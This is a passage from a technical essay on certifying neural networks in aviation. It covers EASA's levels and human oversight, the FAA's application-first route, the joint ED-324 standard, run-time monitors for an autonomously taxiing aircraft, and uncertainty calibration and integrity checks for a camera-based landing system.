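The reduction might also affect which systems EASA accepts at all. A system at level B would move to level C. A limit that excludes level B would still exclude this system if EASA applies the limit before the reduction, but not if EASA applies it afterward.

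### Mitigation for a missing supervisor

In Issue 02, AI safety risk mitigation made up for learning assurance and explainability objectives that a developer could only partly meet. According to the essay, its purpose in Proposed Issue 03 is to manage the dangers of advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. EASA had signalled this change in 2024, when *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a set of slides by its AI programme manager, Soudain, listed "unsupervised automation safety risk mitigation" for Level 3B in the plan for Issue 03. The slides agree with the essay, but a plan and an outsider's summary are modest evidence about a 239-page document. The older purpose may survive in the rules, since EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07, which stops at Level 2, also includes safety risk mitigation.

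Compensating for a missing supervisor differs from compensating for opacity. Engineers who replace a pilot can build a check for each thing the pilot would monitor, such as height, speed and alignment with the runway, but they cannot list the hidden faults of a network that nobody can explain. If mitigation now belongs to Level 3, the developer of an opaque Level 2 system no longer has a separate step for deciding how much uncertainty remains and how to mitigate it. The developer would have to rely on the general safety assessment, the ODD and the person overseeing the system instead.

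The essay describes two replacements for the ordinary supervisor at Level 3. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, engineers build an independent "operational oversight system" to imitate a watchful human.

The alert limits what remote oversight can achieve. If it detects a share *a* of dangerous errors, and the remote supervisor deals with a share *r* of the alerts in time, then

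share of dangerous errors that get through = 1 − *a* × *r*.

If an alert catches 90% of errors and a supervisor handles 95% of alerts, 14.5% of errors get through. A perfect supervisor would only reduce this to 10%, because the alert would still miss those errors. So a developer who wants credit for remote oversight must first supply evidence about the alert.

Delegated oversight also has a legal difficulty. EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, but that article refers to oversight by natural persons, and a machine that emulates a person is not a natural person. Delegated oversight may still be allowed, because Article 108 amends aviation law so that the Act's requirements need only be taken into account. Soudain's slides suggest that EASA saw the problem early. They list fully autonomous AI, a step beyond Level 3B, as future work, "if considered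 acceptable" under Article 14.

### What a human supervisor can catch

At Levels 1 and 2 the supervisor is still present, and much of the protection depends on that person noticing a bad output. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, acknowledged that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. People may trust a system too much or too little. EASA wants the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover, and it tells authorities to ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations.

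Human oversight protects against an opaque system only if the human has another source of information about the same thing. For example, an airliner descending at the usual three degrees and 130 knots reaches the ground about 17 seconds after it passes 200 feet. If a network that locates the runway misplaces it at that point, the pilot has less time than that to notice the error, decide what to do and climb away. This is feasible on a clear day, because the pilot can compare the network's output with the view from the window. In fog, with an autopilot that relies only on the network, the pilot may have nothing to compare the output with.

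Good performance makes the supervisor's task harder. If the network makes one bad error in 10,000 approaches and a pilot flies 300 approaches a year, the pilot will see such an error about once in 33 years. Most pilots would see one or none in their careers, and would learn to trust the display from all their other approaches. Simulator training can expose pilots to these errors, but only to the ones trainers know about.

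Engineers therefore have no good reason to give human oversight full credit as a mitigation by default. They would have to estimate how many of the network's errors a crew would catch in the time available, as they would for a runtime monitor. Trials with crews could provide this estimate for known kinds of error.

### The pilots' objection

Pilots' organisations oppose using unexplained networks at all. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argue that AI on aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance must meet the same standard as any other system. This means people must be able to examine how the AI produces its output. The two organisations therefore call black-box systems, whose processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace, "unsuitable for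 such applications".

They also argue that pilots need a degree of understanding and control that matches their responsibility for the outcome of a flight. An AI system should therefore always offer more than one option and indicate how it selected the options and how confident it is. Over-reliance could lead pilots to neglect their own senses. At the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), a system might stop responding or produce an invented answer without any sign that it has done so.

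In Halldale's article, ECA extends the argument to EASA's framework and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. ECA's position conflicts directly with Level 2, where the system can carry out actions itself.

EASA's remarks in the same article show where it disagrees, though they are not a direct reply. It sees its approach as an extension of existing principles, with more assurance for systems that have more authority or could do more harm. In its conference paper, EASA insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", which is close to what the pilots want. It also does not deny that the systems are opaque. EASA's reasoning for an earlier special condition was that opacity makes these models "look like unverifiable black boxes", according to *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation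 document from the UK CAA, the British aviation regulator.

The pilots and EASA disagree about what "the same standard" means. The pilots think it includes the same kind of understanding, while EASA takes it to mean the same level of safety, shown with other evidence where requirements cannot fully describe a system's behaviour. EASA has the stronger position in principle, because traceability was always a means to safety, and a blanket ban would exclude useful systems whose failures do little harm. But its position holds only if the other evidence exists, and EASA has not yet found enough of it for levels A and B. For those levels, EASA's practice has so far been much the same as the pilots' conclusion.

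The argument from responsibility is harder to answer. A low error rate across a fleet does not help a captain decide whether a particular output is wrong. The confidence levels that the pilots ask for would help, provided that outputs given 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. An opaque network could meet that condition even if no one could trace its reasoning.

### The American route

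The FAA has taken the opposite approach to the same problem. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes EASA's approach as "standards first" and the FAA's as "applications first". Its authors, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from a common process.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles but no detailed certification rules. The agency wants to begin with functions whose failure does little harm, and to gain experience in settings such as drones and cargo flights. It also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility belongs to the designers. Where existing methods are not enough, the FAA and each applicant agree on how to show compliance and record this in an "issue paper".

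The leading example is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It has assurance level D and only gives advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on that basis. The network did not get a lower assurance level for being only part of a larger piece of software.

Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. It is real progress, but the case doesn't include the hardest part of the problem. The network replaces an algorithm that takes a lot of computing power, so engineers can use that algorithm to calculate the right altitude for as many test inputs as they like and compare it with the network's output. Nobody has such an algorithm for finding a runway in a photograph, which is why developers use a network there.

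The FAA and EASA also differ over what evidence should count most. The FAA has identified six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and the completeness of its data. Applicants would have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements. This approach relies more on measuring the finished network than on checking how carefully people developed it.

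That emphasis seems right for an opaque network, since a disciplined process can still produce a bad model. However, the FAA's definition of "unintended behaviour" needs care, because it covers only the output for inputs outside the ODD. A hidden rule that makes the network misplace runways on some ordinary sunny days would not count. It would show up only in the expected error, and only if the tests happened to reveal it.

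### The joint industry standard

Both regulators hope to rely on a standard that industry is writing with their participation. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. Its document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

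SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the committee's seventh draft. The first issue covers only models trained offline on labelled data, a narrower scope than that of NPA 2025-07. Developers may not use it if their hazard assessment calls for an assurance level above C. The committee says this limit guards against "novelty uncertainties". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members, who include the regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B.

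The draft contains a tension found throughout the subject. According to the presentation, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. A runway finder that meets its threshold would therefore be "correct" and still sometimes misplace a runway. The surrounding system has to deal with those errors, so whoever sets the threshold has to know how many that system can handle.

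Work on the standard has taken longer than planned. The first ballot at SAE produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA had worried that the standard might come too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on the development process rather than the deployed model.

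The first issue of the standard does not cover human factors. EASA relies on human oversight for much of the protection at Levels 1 and 2, so developers who follow the standard will still need another way to show that this oversight works. The committee is preparing a separate report on human factors, but that is also still a draft.

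## A monitored neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

An aircraft that is taxiing, or moving along the ground under its own power, is easier to protect than one that is landing because it can usually stop. In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace used taxiing to demonstrate a monitor with a conventional backup, the arrangement that EASA suggests under SRM-02. A neural network estimated the centre line's position from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the engineers built on Deep Taxi, a Boeing system for autonomous taxiing, with partial funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

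In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and described a design meant to stop any such behavior from endangering the aircraft.

### The ASTM architecture

The demonstration followed F3269, a standard that ASTM International first published in 2017 for drones containing functions too complex to certify. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the draft of its second edition, which they helped to write. They trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify protects a complex one that performs better. The standard calls this run-time assurance and divides the work among four parts:

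- The input manager checks data from unassured sources before the other parts use them.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour and selects the response.
- The switch puts either the complex function or a backup in control.
- The recovery function is the backup, which may perform worse but has to keep the aircraft safe.

These four parts need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a steering error could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet level A, while the network may have no assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (second edition, published 2021) offers this as "an alternative to design-time assurance". ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind and says only that it "may be applicable" to aspects of crewed aircraft. EASA is much stricter and does not let a monitor reduce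 the network's assurance level.

The FAA has asked how anyone can be sure that a monitor is right. To address this, the standard requires engineers to list the conditions in which the complex function will operate, such as its range of speeds. For each condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or forbid operation in that condition.

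ASTM also wants developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the monitor observes only the aircraft, because leaving the runway looks the same whichever version of the network is steering. A monitor that reads the network's internal values would need new evidence for each version.

### Three position monitors and a brake

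Cofer's team gave the system two safety goals, to keep the aircraft on the paved surface and to avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily. Three monitors that did not use the network estimated the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line.

The preferred monitor estimated position by adding up GPS velocity readings, so small errors accumulated. A sideways velocity error of 5 centimetres per second, for example, becomes a position error of 3 metres after a minute. A second monitor used conventional image processing to find the painted line. The system used this second estimate to correct the GPS position, and switched to it when GPS was unavailable or less accurate. If both monitors failed, an inertial monitor estimated position by adding up measured accelerations from the last good position. This works only briefly, because a constant acceleration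 error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. The system used this result to decide whether it could return to normal operation after an intervention.

A selector chose the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a "contingency manager" issued one of three commands, NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It considered both the aircraft's present position and the place where it would come to rest if it braked. An invented example shows why the prediction and the SLOW command matter. A small aircraft with wheels 3 metres apart has 13.5 metres to spare on each side of a runway 30 metres wide. It is moving at 10 metres per second, 10 degrees off course, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a one-second delay. The distance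 it needs to stop is

10 × 1 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 35 metres,

which takes it about 6 metres sideways. If the position estimate may be wrong by 3 metres, the system has to brake once the estimated cross-track error reaches about 4.5 metres. At half the speed the aircraft needs only 11 metres to stop and moves 2 metres sideways, so braking can wait until about 8.5 metres. Slowing down gives the network nearly twice as much room to correct itself, and the monitors more time to improve their estimates.

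On a taxiway 7.5 metres wide, the same aircraft would have 2.25 metres to spare on each side, which is less than the possible error in its position. No braking threshold would work there, and the coverage rule would forbid operating with this monitor.

To produce faults, the engineers trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team also generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software followed them. The proofs show that the logic responds correctly to a position estimate, but not that the estimate is correct.

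The demonstration showed that engineers could build such a system and that it could limit the effects of a real defect in a network. Cofer gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The faults also suited the monitors, because the time of day changes a camera image but has no comparable effect on a GPS signal. A harder test would have degraded GPS and the camera together. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) claims only to show how several technologies "could be used" to ensure safe operation.

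Boeing has also demonstrated automated taxiing with machine learning on a Cessna Caravan, in a project with EASA on the requirements for such systems (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*). Other researchers have tried to prove before operation that a network will keep the aircraft on the runway. They replace the camera with a model that generates an image for each position and heading, divide the possible starting states into 128 × 128 cells, and check each cell. The proof applies to the generated images, so its relevance to real operation depends on how closely they resemble real ones. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares generated taxiing images with images held back from training, but applies its proof procedure only to an emergency-braking task.

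### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors put limits on the output, for example by rejecting a centre line that lies outside the pavement. They catch impossible outputs but miss plausible wrong ones, such as a centre line that drifts steadily to the left.

Comparing the network's output with other sensors can catch plausible errors too, as the GPS monitor did. The other sensor only has to be accurate enough to detect danger, so it can be less accurate than the network. This partly answers the FAA's question of why the safe backup is not the primary system. A position estimate that is wrong by 3 metres can be good enough to keep an aircraft on a wide runway but too inaccurate for normal steering.

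Other monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. These monitors are useful when no second sensor measures the same thing, but a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Some monitors therefore check the network's internal values or outputs for signs of error. High uncertainty reported by the network can be one such sign, although *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) warns that a network may be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

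### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, supplied the numbers that the taxiing demonstration lacked, though for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It was wrong on 20.2% of them. The researchers then added three monitors:

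- An operating-conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the declared range for a landing.
- An unfamiliar-image monitor measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy, a measure of how varied the image is. It rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training set.
- An internal-values monitor recorded the ranges of values near the network's output when it detected training runways correctly, and rejected detections that fell outside them.

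Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images. The table converts these shares into detection and false-alarm rates, and adds the error rate among the images each monitor let through.

| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
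| Unfamiliar image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images, as the last column shows. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only somewhat better than chance. An autopilot using only the accepted images would still have received a wrong result more than one time in six.

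The gains from using the monitors together nearly equal the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other. But the gains from independent random filters would also nearly add up. Only the internal-values monitor was clearly better than chance on these images, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

These figures are probably worse than a serious product would achieve. The network and monitors were simple, and the researchers counted a result as wrong if the predicted box around the runway overlapped the true one by less than 70%, so many of the errors may have been harmless. The operating-conditions monitor also rejected some correct results from positions where the network was not meant to work. Dario and colleagues still judged the loss of availability too great for use in safety-critical systems.

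### When the monitor and the network fail together

The benefit of a monitor depends on how many of the errors that actually occur it misses:

rate of dangerous failures = network's error rate × chance that the monitor misses an error that has occurred.

Suppose a network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of these errors. The system then has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is the limit for a "major" failure condition on an airliner. If the network and monitor tend to fail on the same hard inputs and the monitor misses 30% of the errors instead, the rate is 30 per 100,000 hours, or 30 times the limit.

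A developer could easily measure 1% when the true figure is 30%. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of errors in ordinary conditions but 88% in glare from a wet surface. If a third of the network's errors occur in that glare, the overall miss rate is

⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 88% = 30%.

A test that adds random errors to the network's output in ordinary weather would find only the 1%. Network errors do cluster this way. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) gives heavy rain as a typical condition in which vision systems fail more often.

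Dario and colleagues measured a similar effect by corrupting their test images. Under heavy random noise, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 82%. The internal-values monitor also got worse, missing 94% of errors, up from 80%. The monitor relies on values that the network computes, so noise that disrupts the network can disrupt the monitor too.

The unfamiliar-image monitor, which examined the picture directly, caught every error under the same noise, but only by rejecting every image. In thick artificial fog, it caught 96% of errors but also rejected 94% of correct results. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and this monitor caught only 16% of those errors. Together with the internal-values monitor, it caught 29%.

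Shared failures are a familiar problem in conventional engineering. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, notes that the main shared-failure concern in digital control systems for nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to design the copies differently. The GPS monitor is an example of this principle, since glare that confuses a camera does not affect a satellite signal. The monitor that used image processing to find the painted line was less independent, because it also needed a clear picture.

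For the most severe failures, testing cannot establish that the monitor's miss rate is low enough. If the network makes one error per 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss at most one error in a million to meet the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require about 3 million independent errors with no misses, and that many errors would take about 3 billion hours to occur in ordinary operation. Developers can create errors deliberately, as Cofer's team did, but the measured miss rate applies only to the errors they thought to create.

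### False alarms and a safe state

Monitors run continuously while dangerous errors are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many interruptions. Suppose a monitor checks the network once a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It will give 0.36 false alarms per hour. If the network makes one real error per 1,000 hours, there will be 360 false alarms for each real error. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the system acts. That would remove many false alarms but add two seconds to the response, during which an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres.

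False alarms can also cause accidents, because an aircraft that halts on an active runway may be in the path of another that is landing. If one unnecessary halt in a million caused an accident, 0.36 halts per hour would cause 3.6 accidents per 10 million hours, which exceeds the limit of one per 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure condition. Cofer's second safety goal, to avoid unnecessary stops, is therefore about safety as well as convenience.

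The fallback can fail too. If the monitor misses 1% of errors and the fallback fails after 1% of correct alarms, about 2% of errors go uncorrected. With one error per 1,000 hours, that is about two dangerous failures per 100,000 hours, double the earlier figure, plus any accidents that false alarms cause.

A taxiing aircraft can fall back on braking. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area, which is tolerable because it flies over unpopulated land. They also describe a learning autopilot for a small aircraft, which has a conventional recovery function and the pilot as a further backup. None of these options would suit an airliner landing in fog below the height at which it can safely climb away. Under the coverage rule, a network could not control that part of the approach unless engineers built a backup that could complete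 the landing.

More recent work proposes milder responses than a complete handover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a "shield", which changes or blocks a single unsafe action, from a switch that hands control to a verified controller. The shield acts first, and the switch is used when the assumptions behind the network no longer hold. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a shield to the taxiing task, with a network that sorts the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. If an image is compatible with two neighbouring bands, a cautious shield can allow only the steering commands that are safe in both. This avoids some unnecessary stops, but the shield may approve a dangerous command if the network has wrongly ruled out the band the aircraft is actually in.

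### Guards instead of trust in the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for this kind of architecture in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They conclude that, since neither testing nor inspection can justify enough confidence in a trained network, engineers should trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards", some of them conventional enough to assure by established methods. They contrast this with the "trustworthiness" approach, which tries to justify confidence in the network itself through careful training and testing.

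The argument is strongest when the guard can work without AI. An assured guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area supports the same safety claim however well or badly the network performs. It also avoids much of the statistical problem of shared failures, because engineers justify confidence in it by showing that its design is probably free of faults, and a guard without faults cannot fail on inputs that are hard for the network.

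But a guard also needs information about the world, which Bloomfield and Rushby divide into a "domain model" of how things behave and a "local model" of what is currently around the vehicle. Engineers can write the domain model for a taxiing aircraft from the physics of braking and steering. Satellite navigation and an airport map can supply enough of the local model to keep the aircraft on a wide runway, but neither shows a fuel truck parked across the taxiway. If the guard relies on a neural network to detect the truck, the network may miss it, and the guard would then apply verified braking rules to a local model that omits the truck.

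Engineers could give the guard cruder perception, such as radar that detects any large object ahead. Conventional software can process the signal, but the guard may brake for harmless objects or miss hazards that approach from the side. Better perception would allow earlier and gentler responses, but would put AI back into the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe engineers as torn between guards they can assure, which might be unacceptable in use, and guards that work acceptably but can't be assured.

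Bloomfield and Rushby consider whether two different AI perception systems could check each other. If each failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, both would fail once in 100 million uses. Yet no feasible test can validate independence at that level, and there is little reason to expect it, because some scenes are hard for every system. Combining sensors can also introduce faults. Before an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. The software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and never predicted her path. They call this a particularly poor way to combine sensors, but add that nobody knows how to assure the better methods now in use.

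They prefer to use AI guards to reduce how often a conventional guard has to act. Suppose a network creates a dangerous situation every 10 hours on average, and an AI guard resolves 99% of these situations smoothly. The conventional guard then has to brake hard once per 1,000 hours. If shared failures cause the AI guard to miss 30%, the conventional guard has to brake hard once every 33 hours. That would be a serious nuisance, but safety would still depend on the conventional guard. They also suggest having several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with an assured detector to choose between them. A taxiing aircraft might use one guard on a wide runway and a stricter one near parked aircraft.

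With this arrangement, dependent failures between the AI parts mostly affect availability rather than safety. That is a considerable gain, but it requires a conventional guard that can detect every relevant hazard in time and respond safely. The taxiing demonstration met that condition for one hazard, leaving the pavement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many other systems will need guards that use AI to perceive their surroundings. Engineers still have to establish how far they can trust a network's perception in those systems.

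## A vision-based landing system that reports its own uncertainty

If a network estimates its own likely error, the autopilot can give less weight to an uncertain position, and a monitor can reject one that is too uncertain to use. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues, of Stanford University and the Airbus unit A³, built such a network for a camera-based landing system. Its error estimates are useful only if they match the errors it actually makes.

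### From four corners to a position

The system uses one camera image to calculate the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the runway. A neural network locates the runway's four corners in the image. Conventional software, which has the corners' coordinates on the ground, then searches for the pose from which the corners would appear where the network placed them. Each corner provides a horizontal and a vertical measurement, so there are eight measurements for six unknowns, three of position and three of orientation.

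For each measurement, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) instead of a single number. It first produces a coarse grid for each corner, with high values where the corner probably is. An operation called soft argmax then converts these values into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the grid positions as the centre of the curve. This average can fall between grid points, so it is more precise than the grid. Another layer outputs the standard deviation. When the software calculates the pose, it gives more weight to measurements with a small standard deviation.

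Nobody can label a training image with the right standard deviation, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. For one measurement with error *e* and standard deviation *σ*, the usual training loss is, apart from a constant,

loss = *e*² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*.

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with *σ*, and the second penalises a large *σ*. For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 7.3 if the network outputs a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.2 if it outputs 2, and 2.3 if it outputs 10. The loss is lowest when *σ* equals the size of the error. The network has no access to its error on a particular image, so it learns to output the typical size of its errors on images of that kind.

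Valentin and colleagues print this formula with 2 ln *σ* in place of ln *σ*. If their code does the same, the network will learn standard deviations about 29% too small. This may only be a misprint, but their network was slightly overconfident.

### Accuracy on familiar runways

The researchers trained their networks on 10,093 images from LARD, a public collection of runway images, and validated them on another 1,261. They cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. As a baseline, they trained the same networks with a conventional output layer in place of soft argmax. The table gives the average error in pixels.

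| Network | Conventional output layer | Soft argmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. The researchers did not report the resulting position errors in metres or compare their uncertainty estimates with those from any other method.

The accuracy would probably be worse at an unfamiliar airport. Valentin and colleagues split the images randomly between training and validation, apparently without keeping the images of each runway together. Dario and colleagues, who worked with the same collection, found that images of one runway are so similar that a network can do well on a validation image because it has trained on nearly the same picture. They therefore assigned all the images of each runway to either training or validation. They also found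 that only about 64% of LARD's 12,212 training images showed an approach within their operational design domain (ODD).

The crops also made the task easier. The researchers used the runway's true position to choose each crop, so they did not test finding the runway in the full image, which a real system has to do.

### Measuring calibration

A network is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. For a Gaussian distribution, about 68.3% of errors should be smaller than one standard deviation and 95.4% smaller than two. If a network outputs a standard deviation of 1 pixel but the real standard deviation of its errors is 1.2 pixels, it is overconfident, and only about 59.5% of its errors will be smaller than 1 pixel and 90.4% smaller than 2.

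Valentin and colleagues made this comparison at every probability level for the ResNet18 network and found that the stated and observed frequencies were close. For safety-critical use, they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20%, as in the example.

They also measured sharpness, which is how small the standard deviations are. A network could output the same large standard deviation for every image and still be calibrated on average, but its output would not help anyone tell a good measurement from a bad one. The typical standard deviation here was about 1 pixel.

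A calibration curve barely reflects rare large errors, which matter most for safety. In a Gaussian distribution, an error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million measurements. If the network were wildly wrong once in 1,000 measurements instead, the curve would move by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice on a graph.

There is some evidence that errors of this kind are not Gaussian. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that locate joints and other points on people in everyday photographs. Replacing the Gaussian with a distribution that assigns more probability to large errors reduced the average gap between stated and observed frequencies from 0.060 to 0.002 for one network. Knees and ankles were difficult because the network often confused left and right legs. Runway corners may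 be easier, but a network can also mistake one line across a runway for another.

### Rejecting bad measurements

Because a network can report low uncertainty when it is wrong, Valentin and colleagues added a check adapted from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a technique used in satellite navigation. A satellite receiver with more signals than it needs can test whether they are consistent. The landing system has two more measurements than unknowns, so it can run the same test on its measurements of the runway corners.

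The software calculates the pose that fits all the corners best and works out where the corners should appear from there. It divides each remaining discrepancy by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fact that it fitted the pose to the same measurements. If the network's errors are Gaussian and calibrated, the total *T* exceeds a threshold *t* with probability

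P(*T* > *t*) = e^(−*t*/2).

A threshold of 23 therefore gives one false alarm in 100,000 images. This rate depends heavily on calibration. If the standard deviations are too small by the factor of 1.2 in the example above, every total is 1.44 times too large, and the same threshold gives about 34 false alarms in 100,000 images. If the standard deviations are too large, the check will raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

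To test the check, the researchers took a mistake in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too near, and simulated a similar error on all the validation images. The resulting totals were clearly separate from the normal ones. This shows that the check works on one large error of a kind that is easy to detect, since no pose makes a 3-kilometre runway look 184 metres shorter without moving the other corners. The researchers did not report false-alarm or missed-detection rates, try smaller errors, or test the system on video or in flight. They acknowledge that it still needs validation on real images.

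The check also fails when the errors in all four corners are consistent with some other pose, because the discrepancies disappear and the software accepts a wrong position. For example, if the network located the corners of the wrong runway at an airport with two parallel runways of the same size, the fit would be perfect, but the estimated position would be off by the distance between the runways. The validation images could not have revealed this fault. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the collection covered only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic.

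### How wrong an accepted position can be

A position that passes the check may still be wrong, so a pilot or autopilot needs a limit on the remaining error. Satellite navigation uses a "protection level" for this, a bound that holds with a set probability even if there is an undetected fault. If the bound is larger than the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable. The same team worked out such bounds for the landing camera. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate each one as

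protection level = *g* × *λ* + *k* × *σ*.

Here *λ* is the largest inconsistency the check might miss, and *g* is how far the worst fault moves the position per unit of inconsistency. The last term allows for ordinary noise.

In the simulation, a camera is 1 kilometre from a runway 50 metres wide, and each measurement has 1 pixel of noise. With only the runway's four corners, the bound on the distance along the approach is over 400 metres. Moving the aircraft forward and tilting its nose change the picture in nearly the same way, so they are hard to distinguish using the camera alone. Adding points along the runway edges, to make 30 in total, reduces the bound to under 26 metres. At 2 kilometres, supplying the aircraft's orientation from another instrument lowers the bound along the approach from over 700 metres to under 140, and the sideways bound to about 2.5 metres.

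Sub-pixel accuracy can thus come with a very weak guarantee about position. The simulation also indicates that a developer should locate more points and use other instruments to strengthen that guarantee.

The bounds depend on how often the network badly misplaces a point. Satellite operators have records of past faults, but no comparable records exist for networks, so Bruvik and colleagues assumed that faults are independent and affect each point one time in 10,000. On that assumption, the network would misplace all four corners in one in 10¹⁶ images. But if it chooses the wrong parallel runway, that single mistake misplaces all four. The researchers accept that anyone using these bounds would first have to establish the real fault rate and validate the calibration.

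### Other sources of uncertainty estimates

Valentin and colleagues had the network predict the variance directly, which takes only one run per image. Klushyn and colleagues added this ability to an already trained network by freezing it and attaching new layers that output only the uncertainty. This required 4% to 16% more computation. The original outputs stay the same, so the developer may avoid repeating earlier certification work. However, nothing makes the variances grow when the camera records something new, as in the earlier example of the snowy runway.

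The ensemble method described earlier, which compares several trained networks, responds better to unfamiliar images but multiplies the computation. A fully Bayesian method would calculate a probability for every possible set of weights, which is impractical for a large network. Monte Carlo dropout approximates the Bayesian method with far less computation. Engineers switch off a random selection of the network's units, run the image, and repeat many times with different selections. The spread of the outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. This method needs only one trained network, but the many runs per image make it hard to process images as fast as the camera supplies them.

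None of these methods guarantees that the true value lies within the stated range. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) therefore uses conformal prediction.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to the outputs of any trained model, using the errors it made on a set of labelled cases. For a network that locates runway corners, it could work like this:

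1. Set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Run the network on each image and record a score, such as the largest distance in pixels between a predicted corner and the true one.
3. Choose *α*, the share of misses that is acceptable, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
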